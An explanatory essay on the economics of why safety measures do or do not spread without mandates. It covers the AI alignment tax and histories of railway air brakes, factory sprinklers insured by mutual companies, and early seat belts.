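# Safety measures that pay for themselves: how some spread without mandates, and which AI alignment techniques resemble them

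## Why a firm may or may not gain from making a product safer

A safety measure is a device, design or procedure that makes harm from a product or activity less likely or less severe, such as a seat belt, a factory sprinkler or an encrypted web connection. Some measures spread because they save their adopters money or help them sell more. Others spread because a private body with enough market power insists on them, and some spread only when the law requires them. Economists have studied these differences for decades, mostly in research on product safety, accident law and markets with poor information.

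The same differences now matter for artificial intelligence. An alignment technique is meant to make an AI system avoid harm and do what its developers and users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to encourage or enforce adoption among the questions on which evidence is still lacking.

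### Three questions and one rule

Arguments about safety measures often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether a measure reduces harm, whether its benefit to society exceeds its cost, and whether the firm that has to install it gains. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and cuts the owner's accident losses by $100. If buyers know this, they will gladly pay $25 more for the saw, and the manufacturer will fit the guard. If the guard cost $150 instead, it would prevent just as many injuries, but the buyer would be paying $150 to avoid $100 of losses. A 2012 article in *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute, makes the general point that in a competitive market the cost of extra safety ends up in the price, so consumers are better off only if they value the improvement more than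 the price increase.

The third question needs separate treatment because a firm does not bear all the harm it causes. Let c be the cost of the measure to the firm, and b what the firm gets back in savings and extra sales. Let h be the expected harm to outsiders that the measure avoids, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Finally, let s be the share of that harm, between 0 and 1, that the firm would have to pay for. Then:

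- the firm adopts the measure when b + s·h is greater than c;
- society gains from the measure when b + h is greater than c.

A measure that meets the first condition pays for itself. The two conditions differ by (1 − s)·h, the harm that falls on other people instead of the firm. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision or the sale.

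If c = 100, b = 60, h = 200 and s = 0.1, adopting the measure brings the firm 60 + 20 = 80 and costs it 100, so the firm declines even if nobody there is careless or malicious. Society would have gained 60 + 200 − 100 = 160.

The firm would adopt the measure if s were high enough or the cost low enough. If s rises to 0.2, the firm breaks even (60 + 40 = 100), and at any higher share it adopts. If s stays at 0.1, the firm adopts at any cost below 80. At a cost of 70, for example, it gains 10. The externality remains in this second case, because the firm still ignores nine tenths of the harm to outsiders, but it no longer affects the firm's decision.

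The rule is a simplification, and b is its weakest part. Some of a firm's extra sales are taken from its rivals, and society gains nothing from that transfer. But b understates the benefit to society whenever buyers undervalue their own safety.

### Harm to strangers

Polinsky and Shavell distinguish harm to customers from harm to strangers. A pizza parlor would lose business if its pizzas gave people food poisoning, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. They also cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. This example is more an illustration than a test, because many things affect an oil company's quarterly revenue. Harm to customers therefore affects the firm through b, in lost sales, while harm to strangers affects it mainly through s, which depends on liability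 (a legal or contractual duty to pay for harm that has occurred).

Liability seldom raises s to 1. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons: the firm may be unable to pay in full, and it may never be sued. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models the first reason. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything it legally owes.

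In the worked example, s might be 0.1 because the firm can't pay for most of the damage. Suppose the expected harm of 200 is a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 20,000, and the firm has assets of 2,000 and no insurance. It can never pay more than a tenth of the damage, even if every victim sues and wins. If there is also a 50% chance that nobody traces the disaster to the firm, s drops to 0.05. The larger the possible disaster relative to the firm, the less the threat of liability adds to its incentive to take care. In the extreme case, an AI system causes human extinction, so h is as large as it can be and s is zero. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, noted that the system's developer would not be liable to anyone.

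### When the buyer is the one protected

When only the customer is at risk, the market sometimes gives firms good reason to make their products safer. Polinsky and Shavell report that the painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% of its market to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. By the end of the year it had recovered only to 24%, after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90% in 1996 after an outbreak of *E. coli* killed one person and made sixty others ill. Firms can also gain from selling safer products. Volvo has been able to charge a premium for its cars, and Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in large part because its planes carry a parachute for the whole aircraft.

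These are easy cases, though, because the harm was sudden and frightening and the press could attach it to a brand. Polinsky and Shavell accept that sales respond much less, or not at all, when harms are small, rare, concealed, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product. They expect markets to work best for widely sold goods, which draw attention from journalists and regulators, and less well for products such as a space heater sold in small numbers by a local manufacturer.

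Buyers can also be wrong about a risk, and b depends on what they believe. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 after reports that the cars accelerated by themselves, but a later US study attributed the acceleration to drivers. Buyers can also underestimate a risk. If chainsaw buyers think that the $25 guard will save them only $15, they will not pay for it, and the manufacturer will leave it off even though it would have saved buyers $100.

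A different information failure arises when buyers understand the risk but cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed this with used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price drives out the better of the remaining cars, and the average falls again. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than it costs,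 so no cars are sold.

Safety is a kind of quality, and a firm that adds a safety feature buyers can't see is in the same position as the owner of a good used car. Buyers can't tell its product from a less safe one, so a firm that spends 100 on the feature has to sell at the same price as a competitor that spent nothing. Its b from sales is close to zero, however much customers would pay for a product they knew to be safe. Akerlof observed that in such markets, good quality slightly raises the average reputation of all sellers, so most of the return goes to the group and hardly any to the seller who paid for it.

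Real markets seldom collapse like this, because institutions develop to supply the missing information. Akerlof's examples are guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers avoid the same brand next time; and licences, such as those doctors and barbers hold. He also warned that such private institutions tend to concentrate power.

### When other firms adopt too

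So far b has been a fixed number, but for some measures it depends on how many others have adopted the same measure. Economists call this a network effect. For example, suppose a ship's radio beacon warns only ships carrying the same beacon. The first owner gets no benefit, but the protection grows as more ships adopt the beacon, until it covers every other ship at sea.

With c still at 100 and s·h at 20, a firm adopts the measure once b passes 80. Suppose b rises steadily from 40 when no firm has the measure to 120 when every firm has it, reaching 80 when half of them do. Below that point, no firm gains by adopting on its own, so the measure can stay unused for years even though all the firms would be better off with it. Once more than half have adopted, each remaining firm gains by joining, and adoption continues until every firm has the measure. An outside push therefore needs to last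 only until more than half the firms have adopted.

Network effects can also be negative. A safety feature that wins customers because competitors lack it is worth less to each seller once all of them offer it. If this advantage makes adoption fast at first, adoption may still slow well before every seller offers the feature.

### Routes to adoption

Five routes bring safety measures into use, and each changes a different part of the firm's calculation.

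- The measure gets cheaper, through better engineering, larger production runs or tools that make it easier to install. This lowers c.
- Customers ask for it and will pay for it. This raises b, provided that they can see what they are buying.
- Liability makes the firm pay for more of the harm, which raises s. Insurance can turn a remote possibility of paying damages into a yearly bill: if an insurer charges less to firms that have the measure, the saving counts toward b at once.
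- A gatekeeper demands it. A gatekeeper is a private body whose access or approval others need, such as an insurer, a browser maker or a very large customer, and a condition that a non-government body sets is a private requirement. If the firm in the worked example would lose another 500 in business without the gatekeeper's approval, its b goes from 60 to 560, and the measure itself is no better than it was.
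- A mandate compels it. A mandate is a requirement set by law or by a government regulator, and it attaches a penalty to refusal or shuts the product out of the market.

None of the five works well everywhere. Liability is expensive to run. Polinsky and Shavell report that for each dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident through the courts, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. They also report that product liability brought no measurable gain in safety for the few widely sold products that researchers have studied, which they attribute to market forces and regulation having already achieved most of the possible improvement. That finding concerns customers, and they think the case for liability is stronger where the victims are strangers. The weakness of mandates is that a regulator may know less about the risk than the firm does. Shavell (1983), in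 *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, weighs this ignorance against the gaps in liability and concludes that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best.

Firms can be under pressure to adopt a safety measure even when no mandate requires it. A small supplier can no more ignore its largest customer than it can ignore a statute. Courts, which are part of the state, can hold a firm liable even when no regulator has written a rule. Firms may also adopt a measure early because they expect a mandate, which from outside looks just like enthusiasm. Conversely, a law can get credit for adoption that happened before it. If nine firms in ten have already adopted a measure when the law arrives, the law explains at most the remaining tenth. In any particular case, it is useful to find out what a firm would have lost by refusing, and who would have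 imposed that loss.

### The cost of aligning an AI system

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. It consists of c in the adoption rule and any sales the developer loses because the safer system performs worse. People say a technique has a negative alignment tax when it makes a system both safer and more capable or more valuable, as in *The case for a negative alignment tax*.

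In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, separated lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned one. Leike thought even a 10% tax of this kind might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because it makes the model 10% more expensive than its competitors, and customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch. Even for a developer with no rivals, a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the two basic responses, which are to make developers willing to pay the tax or to make the tax smaller. For a profit-seeking firm, that willingness would have to come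 from b and s·h.

Who collects b also matters, because the company that trains a model is often not the company that offers it to the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the model gives unqualified advice or produces toxic text. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but it recovers only the part of that benefit it can bargain for in fees. To illustrate with numbers that are not Tsoy's, suppose some safety training costs the provider 60 and saves each of ten customers 10. If bargaining leaves the provider with half of the 100 saved, it gets 50 and does not do the work. The customers would be willing to pay the missing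 10 between them, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors whose cost falls on paying customers and leaves out catastrophic risks.

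## Railway air brakes and factory sprinklers

In the second half of the nineteenth century, American railways and textile mills could buy safety equipment that might also save them money. The air brake let one engineer stop a whole train, and the automatic sprinkler put out small fires before they spread. Passenger railways and New England mill owners adopted this equipment without a federal mandate. Most freight railways did not, and in 1893 Congress passed a law requiring power brakes and automatic couplers.

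### How the air brake worked

In the 1860s, brakemen slowed a train by turning a handwheel on each car, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. On freight trains they did this from the tops of moving cars. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. It used compressed air to apply the brakes, so they stopped working if the train broke in two.

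Westinghouse's later automatic brake, described in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984), used air pressure to hold the brakes off instead. Compressed air fills a reservoir on every car and a pipe that runs the length of the train. While the pressure in the pipe stays up, a "triple valve" on each car keeps the brakes off. To stop, the engineer lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure moves the triple valve, which lets air flow from the car's reservoir into a cylinder that applies the brakes. If the train splits, the air escapes from the pipe and the brakes come on by themselves.

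The energy that brakes must absorb rises with a train's weight and the square of its speed, so a train going twice as fast needs four times as much braking. Brakemen had to set hand brakes one at a time, so a railway could get more braking only by putting more men on the train. Air brakes let the engineer set all the brakes from the cab, so a railway could run faster or heavier trains without hiring more brakemen, or run the same trains with fewer.

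Passenger railways adopted the air brake quickly, and Usselman judges the switch virtually complete by 1877. In 1889, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had the automatic version, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

Part of the difference lay in who was at risk. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, describes lurid newspaper headlines and drawings of train wrecks that frightened some Americans out of travelling by rail. Bad brakes could lose a passenger railway fares, but on freight trains they mainly endangered the railway's own employees, and shippers had little reason to ask how many brakemen had fallen from the car roofs.

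### Why freight trains lagged

Passenger cars mostly stayed with the company that owned them, but freight cars travelled across the country behind different companies' locomotives. Usselman identifies this interchange as an obstacle that the passenger business did not have.

An air brake works only if air can reach it, and a car without the pipe cuts off every car behind it. If a share p of all freight cars have the equipment and a yard makes up a long train at random, an average of p/(1 − p) cars behind the locomotive will have working air brakes. That average is less than 0.1 at 8%, one at 50%, and nine at 90%. Yard crews could raise it by moving the equipped cars to the front, but this took time, and at 8% a train of 40 cars would still have had only about three with working brakes. The car's owner paid for the brake, but the railway hauling the car, often a different company, got the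 better braking.

This is the network effect described earlier, in which no firm gains much by going first. Some western railways went ahead anyway, including the Union Pacific, the Santa Fe and the Northern Pacific. Good brakes were worth more to them because their routes crossed mountains, and Usselman adds that common ownership helped the western companies act together. By 1891, 75% to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to a book footnote published online by Stanford University.

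The equipment was also not ready, so a railway that refused freight air brakes in 1885 was refusing an unfinished product. In 1886 and 1887 the Master Car-Builders' Association, an industry body, tested brakes on long freight trains at Burlington, Iowa. When the engineer let air out at the front, the drop in pressure took so long to reach the rear that the rear cars rolled into front cars that were already braking. Several western railways had complained of the resulting shocks. In 1887 Westinghouse enlarged the pipe and changed the triple valve so that a pressure wave set off the brakes along the whole train almost at once.

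Historians disagree about how much the finished air brake was worth. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, writes that the new brakes and couplers raised productivity as well as safety, and that railways began to install them after 1888. The economic historian Albert Fishlow, whose work Usselman discusses, found that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails, and suggested that the railways were right to delay. Usselman replies that Fishlow may be correct in hindsight, but that managers at the time did not fully understand what air brakes would do for them. In their letters, the managers argued over whether faster freight trains would be worth having at all.

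If Fishlow is right, coordination was only part of the problem, because many freight railways would have gained little from air brakes even if every other company had fitted them. The western railways had the steepest hills and adopted the brakes early, which also fits this explanation.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Couplers were the other great danger. The standard link-and-pin coupler was an iron loop held by a pin, and a man had to stand between two cars as they came together and guide the loop into its socket. Experienced men often had fingers missing. Eli Janney's coupler, patented in 1873, worked like two hands with hooked fingers and locked by itself when the cars met. The Master Car-Builders obtained a partial waiver of the patent in 1888, and the Janney type became the industry's standard. Like the air brake, it was most useful when the next car had a matching one.

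By McDonald's figures, one in nine trainmen (the men who worked on the trains themselves) suffered an injury in 1893, and one in 115 died. The railways generally opposed safety legislation because of its cost and its expected effect on operations, and the railway unions supported it. The Safety Appliance Act, passed in March 1893, made three main demands of railways engaged in interstate commerce:

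- Locomotives had to have power brakes and the equipment to operate brakes on the cars.
- Enough cars in each train had to have power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes.
- Cars had to couple automatically on impact, and men had to be able to uncouple them without going between them.

Each violation carried a fine of $100. The Act also stopped railways from arguing that an employee hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

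The deadline was 1 January 1898, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended it to August 1900. Many railways had said they could not afford brakes because of the depression of the mid-1890s. According to Aldrich, the new equipment was in wide use by 1900. A second Act, in 1903, required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train, and the Commission raised the minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910. The first Act had also ordered railways to keep the brakes on equipped cars connected and in use. McDonald says this provision was meant to make railways maintain the brakes as well as buy them.

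McDonald gives yearly counts of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. Divided by the number of trainmen employed, they give these rates:

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1898 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The Act probably didn't cause most of the first drop. The death rate fell by a third between 1893 and 1894, years before the deadline and during a depression, when railways had less freight to move. The later fall in injuries is better evidence of the Act's effect. The injury rate fell by 63% from 1898 to 1901, a period that included the extended deadline. As a rough comparison, Aldrich's figures show coupling deaths among trainmen in Britain, where the Act did not apply, falling by about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, while the American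 rate fell by more than half between 1893 and 1901.

Braking also became safer. Aldrich reports that deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions, the typical ways brakemen died, fell from 3.25 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 2.03 in 1901. The death rate from all causes fell by slightly less, from 8.52 to 7.35, so the rate from other causes must have risen slightly. American trainmen in 1901 were still more than three times as likely to die at work as British ones.

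### Insurers who inspected the mills

Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, faced a different obstacle. He had made his mill safer against fire, but his insurer refused his request for a lower premium, according to *Our history* by the insurance company FM. Like the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's model, Allen was offered a price based on the average. In 1835 he and other mill owners formed a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, that insured only well-protected factories.

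Members paid a premium at the start of each term and got back whatever the company did not spend on losses and expenses. A member who prevented a fire therefore saved money for everyone in the company, including himself. Because members shared the cost of each other's fires, the company had reason to inspect its members' properties. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, describes this arrangement at the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, which he had led since 1878. In 1850 the company charged from 40 cents per $100 insured for some storehouses to $1.50 for certain mills. Atkinson understood these rates to be three quarters of what stock insurers, which belong to shareholders, charged for the same property.

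When Atkinson took over, officers of the mutuals were inspecting mills about once a year, in what he called a desultory manner. He introduced quarterly inspections and cancelled the policies of mills that could not meet a proper standard. He sorted the insured properties into ten classes and found that losses had used up more than 60% of the premiums in one class and only 10% in another. The company raised rates for the worst classes and required better protection. Paper mills, for example, paid more until their owners rebuilt them more safely, and in the ten years before 1900 no paper mill fire cost the company more than $5,000.

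Some of the precautions paid for themselves in unexpected ways. After overheated machine bearings started fires, the company tested lubricating oils and found that most gave off flammable vapour. Makers improved their oils and prices fell. Several members told Atkinson that they saved more on lubricants over the next two years than they paid for insurance.

### How sprinklers spread

Mills had earlier relied on perforated pipes to fight fires. Someone had to open a valve, and water then poured over the entire floor, not just the part that was burning. Dana (1919), in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, describes failures of this system at two mills in Fall River, Massachusetts. In 1882, the pipes on three floors of the Flint Mill needed more water than the supply could provide, and the mill burned down at a loss of about $569,000. Two years later, a fire at the Sagamore company reached the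 valve tower before anyone could open the valves.

An automatic sprinkler opens when heat melts the solder holding its outlet shut, at about 160°F (71°C), so only the sprinklers near the fire open. Automatic sprinklers were on sale by the 1870s, but few mills had them. Atkinson credits a very few manufacturers with installing them on their own initiative. Some of his fellow insurers were sceptical, and two were firmly opposed. Atkinson believed that larger factories and faster machinery would ruin the mutuals unless they controlled fires better, and he told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". By his account, more than half the work was done within ten years and all of it within twenty.

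A mill that refused sprinklers could therefore lose its membership in the mutuals and have to go back to the stock insurers, rather than just pay a little more. The stock insurers were slower to act. Dana reports that a committee of them praised an automatic sprinkler in 1875, but that the companies apparently did nothing further for about ten years. He considered insurers' rebates "undoubtedly the most powerful factor" in the growth of the sprinkler business once the stock companies began to offer lower rates too.

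Atkinson gives no payback time for sprinklers, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Sprinklers cost about 1% of the value of the property, or $1,000 for a mill worth $100,000. Over fifty years the company's losses had averaged 16.5 cents per $100 insured, and he expected full sprinkler protection to cut this to 10 cents or less. That would save this mill about $65 a year, so the sprinklers would pay for themselves in about 15 years.

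That is probably too pessimistic. The fifty-year average includes many years in which some mills had sprinklers. It also leaves out the profits owners lost while a burnt mill stood idle, which Atkinson thought might matter more than the damage itself. An owner's saving also depended on what insurance would have cost without sprinklers. If sprinklers reduced the bill by 50 cents per $100, a plausible amount for a mill that had been paying $1.50, the owner would recover their cost in two years. Atkinson wrote that members had long since recovered more than they spent on fire protection. He was not a neutral witness, having promoted sprinklers for twenty years, but his members kept renewing their policies. The amount insured by the factory mutuals grew from less than $200 million in 1878 to about $1 billion in 1900.

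Even so, they covered only about 4% of the property insured against fire in the United States. Atkinson explained that the system could not safely extend to crowded city districts, where an owner might take every precaution and still have a dangerous neighbour. He accused insurers outside the system of "betting that bad risks will not burn".

### What a worker's life cost an employer

The factory mutuals paid for burnt buildings, machinery and stock but not for dead or injured workers, and employers seldom paid much for them either. Aldrich explains that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, been partly at fault, or been hurt by a fellow employee's actions. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Employers may have had to offer higher pay for dangerous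 jobs, which would have put some of the cost of accidents back on them.

A worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200, so the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the industry about $62,000, or roughly five cents for each of its nearly 1.3 million freight cars. No railway would have replaced its couplers to save so little. The calculation leaves out injuries, which were far more common, but they would have had to be very expensive to make replacing the couplers worthwhile.

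Sprinklers also protected workers, because they put fires out early. But a property insurer had no financial reason to care about precautions that saved only lives, such as unlocked doors and enough stairs. The Pemberton Mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, collapsed and caught fire in 1860, killing around a hundred people. Atkinson's book mentions it as the company's only legal dispute, which was settled by working out the property's value after the collapse and before the fire. Insurance for AI developers would have the same limit if it covered only their own losses.

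Atkinson cared about such dangers, but outside the mutual system he could do little about them. In Boston he found a brush factory in four old houses, where two hundred women and children worked with one or two usable stairways. He described it in a newspaper without naming it, and the owner came to him for advice and built a safe factory. He had less success with the city's schools, which had a single folding iron ladder as a fire escape. He appealed to mayors and committees for about twenty years, then gave up and predicted that nothing would change until children died.

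On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Waist Company in New York killed 146 workers, most of them young women. The factory, on the top three floors of a ten-storey building, had no sprinklers, and a locked door blocked one exit. The building was fire-resistant and survived. A jury acquitted the factory's two owners of manslaughter, and they later settled civil claims for about $75 per victim. Sprinklers were proven by then, and thousands of mill owners had found them worth buying, but nothing in the Triangle owners' position made them do the same. In 1912, New York passed a law requiring sprinklers in tall factories with many workers on the upper floors. Dana's handbook, first published in 1914, has a chapter on sprinklers as a protection to life that covers the need for legislation.

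Other laws made accidents more expensive for employers. Aldrich estimates that a federal liability law of 1908 increased the cost of a railway worker's death from about $200 to about $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-four states passed workers' compensation laws, which required employers to pay a fixed amount for every injury, whoever was to blame. Large companies then set up safety departments and put guards on their machines. In the steel industry, deaths per million hours worked fell from 0.40 in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939, though lower staff turnover and electric power also made factories safer. Small companies improved less. Their insurers charged them essentially the same premium whatever their accident record, so a small employer saved almost nothing by preventing an injury.

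## Seat belts

A seat belt helps only if it is installed and then fastened. A carmaker or buyer decides once whether to install it, but each occupant decides whether to fasten it on every trip. Automatic sprinklers, once installed in a mill, required no such second decision from the owner. In the United States, only a minority of cars had belts because buyers wanted them, and the rest got them because the law required it. Even then, most people didn't fasten them until further laws required them to.

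### Nash and Ford

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Nash Motors installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later, the company found that owners had used only 1,000 of them. The car executive George Romney later told Congress that customers had wanted dealers to take the belts out.

Nobody had yet made a serious effort to explain belts to the public, and the evidence for them came mostly from aircraft. In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University began collecting detailed reports on car crashes from police and doctors in parts of three states. They found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many motorists believed it would save their lives. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 without, matched by make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found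 about 60% less injury in the cars with belts.

Ford advertised its 1956 models partly on a set of safety features called "Lifeguard Design". The standard features were stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and a mirror backed with plastic to hold broken glass. Lap belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. Ronan prices belts and padding together at $25 and padding alone at $16, which leaves $9 for the belts. The Henry Ford's museum record, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, also lists the belts at $9. Installation cost another $12 a pair, and elsewhere Ronan puts the installed price of two front belts at about $30.

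Ford was unsure that customers wanted seat belts, so it did not make them standard. Each belt cost a manufacturer about $5, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford hoped to sell would have cost $37.5 million. It did raise its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of that for safety.

General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, refused to help pay for the Cornell research, which Ford and Chrysler supported. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that carmakers should not even offer them as an option. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry never published it. GM's Chevrolet division advertised horsepower and styling. By late autumn, however, Ford's campaign had led GM, its main competitor, to offer belts too.

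### How many buyers ordered belts

The car industry came to cite the 1956 Ford as proof that "safety doesn't sell". In a popular version of the story, only 2% of Ford's customers chose belts. Roborace's *Did Cars Have Seat Belts in the 1960s?* repeats that number without naming a source.

Ronan's figures are higher and easier to trace. The claim that one buyer in seven ordered belts comes from a November 1956 Ford press release, which Ronan cites through a book by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Ronan also gives 11.2%, or about one in nine, from Paul Halpern's 1972 doctoral dissertation. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline A New Flavor in an Old Wrapper* says that 20% of the cars had belts, and that the share would have been higher if Ford's supplier had kept up.

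Testimony to Congress in the summer of 1956 favors the estimate that 11.2% of buyers ordered belts over the estimate of 2%. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, said that buckle makers used to supplying about 50 a month suddenly had orders from Ford for 1,000 a day. Ford sold about 1.47 million of the cars. If each buyer who wanted belts took two, a 2% share would have required about 59,000 buckles, or two months of orders at that rate. An 11.2% share would have required about 329,000, or eleven months of orders, which fits better with the shortage McNamara described. The 2% figure also can't be the share of buyers who took any of the optional equipment, because Ford reported that 45% ordered the padding.

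The 11% figure is therefore the best supported. One in seven is possible, but it comes from a company describing its own success. Both figures exceeded Ford's expectations and compare well with those for other new options. Only 4% of Ford's customers ordered power steering in its first year, though it cost much more than seat belts.

But Ronan goes too far in calling belts "extremely attractive to customers". About eight in nine Ford buyers turned down belts that cost $9 before installation, during the industry's most expensive safety campaign to date. Ronan estimates that 5% to 7% of buyers across all makes bought belts.

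### Why Ford stopped advertising safety

Chevrolet began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955. A month later, Ford's top managers told the public relations department to play down safety, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned it. Curbside Classic quotes Henry Ford II, the company's head, as complaining, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

The year's sales figures do not show that the campaign hurt Ford. Its factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Its share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, and GM's stayed at 50.8%. Chevrolet also had newly restyled cars that year, while Ford's had hardly changed. Some Ford officials believed the safety features had sold an extra 200,000 cars, though this is impossible to check. In January, the managers could see only that Chevrolet was ahead.

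Nader offered another explanation. He wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that GM also lobbied former colleagues in senior jobs at Ford. GM reportedly worried that talk of crashes would put people off driving. If that was right, a safety advertisement could win Ford a customer from Chevrolet but hurt carmakers as a group by frightening other people out of buying a car. Nader was the industry's best-known critic, and his account is hard to confirm. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time* treats the GM story as one of several theories.

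Ford stopped publicizing its Lifeguard safety features but continued to offer them. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* says they were still available in 1959.

### Why so few people wanted belts

The person who wears a seat belt gets most of the benefit, so belts ought to have been easy to sell. Belts also protect other people in the car. Kidd's *Seat belts*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that in a frontal crash an unbelted passenger sitting behind a belted driver raises the driver's risk of death by 137%. But this protection of others is a small part of a belt's value, and it can't explain why people refused to protect themselves.

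Part of the explanation is that each trip is very safe. Suppose a motorist makes 1,000 trips a year and has a 1-in-5,000 chance of dying in a crash that year, roughly the American average in the mid-1950s. According to Kidd, modern lap and shoulder belts reduce deaths among people in the front seats of cars by 45%. At that rate, wearing a belt reduces the motorist's chance of death by about 1 in 11 million for one trip and about 1 in 220 over fifty years of driving. Anyone who thinks about one trip at a time will find even two seconds of buckling hard to justify, and thousands of trips without a crash will seem to confirm that the belt was unnecessary.

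Many people also thought belts were dangerous, because a belt might trap them in a burning or sinking car. In Cornell's data, only 0.2% of crashes with injuries involved fire and 0.3% involved water. Even in those crashes, a belted driver was more likely to stay conscious and get out.

Other complaints were reasonable. Early belts were uncomfortable and stained clothes. When the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands in 1956, all of them left some colour on its test fabric. Adding belts to an existing car took two or three hours and required drilling through the floor, with some risk of hitting a fuel line. Ronan lists cost among the barriers in 1955 but writes elsewhere that there was no significant cost barrier. $30 was a lot to pay for belts that the buyer expected to leave unfastened.

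A worse problem was that many belts did not work. In the Consumers Union tests, 26 of the 39 brands failed to meet minimum standards. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets gave way. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options on their own cars. Shoppers could not see these faults, so good belt makers, like Akerlof's honest used-car sellers, had trouble showing that their products were better. A common standard would have helped, and in late 1954 insurers, belt makers and others met to start work on one. The carmakers' association, whose dominant member was GM, called the project premature, and the standards body dropped it. The Society of Automotive Engineers published recommendations in November 1955, but they did not keep bad belts off the market. Within about a year, the number of belt makers grew from eight to more than a hundred.

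Insurers had made sprinklers profitable for mill owners, but they could do less to encourage seat belt use. At least one company cut its premium by 10% for customers who installed two or more belts. The discount only rewarded installing belts, because insurers couldn't see whether drivers wore them.

### Belts in every car

In 1959 Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, which joins a lap strap and a diagonal chest strap at a single buckle beside the hip. A lap belt alone lets the upper body swing forward into the steering wheel or dashboard. The three-point belt also holds the chest, and spreads the force of a crash over the pelvis, ribs and shoulder. Bohlin later studied 28,000 accidents in Sweden and found no deaths among belted occupants at speeds below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted occupants died at all speeds.

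Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point belt for free. That removed one cost of adopting a better belt but gave American customers no new reason to ask for one, and three-point belts did not become common in American-made cars until the 1970s.

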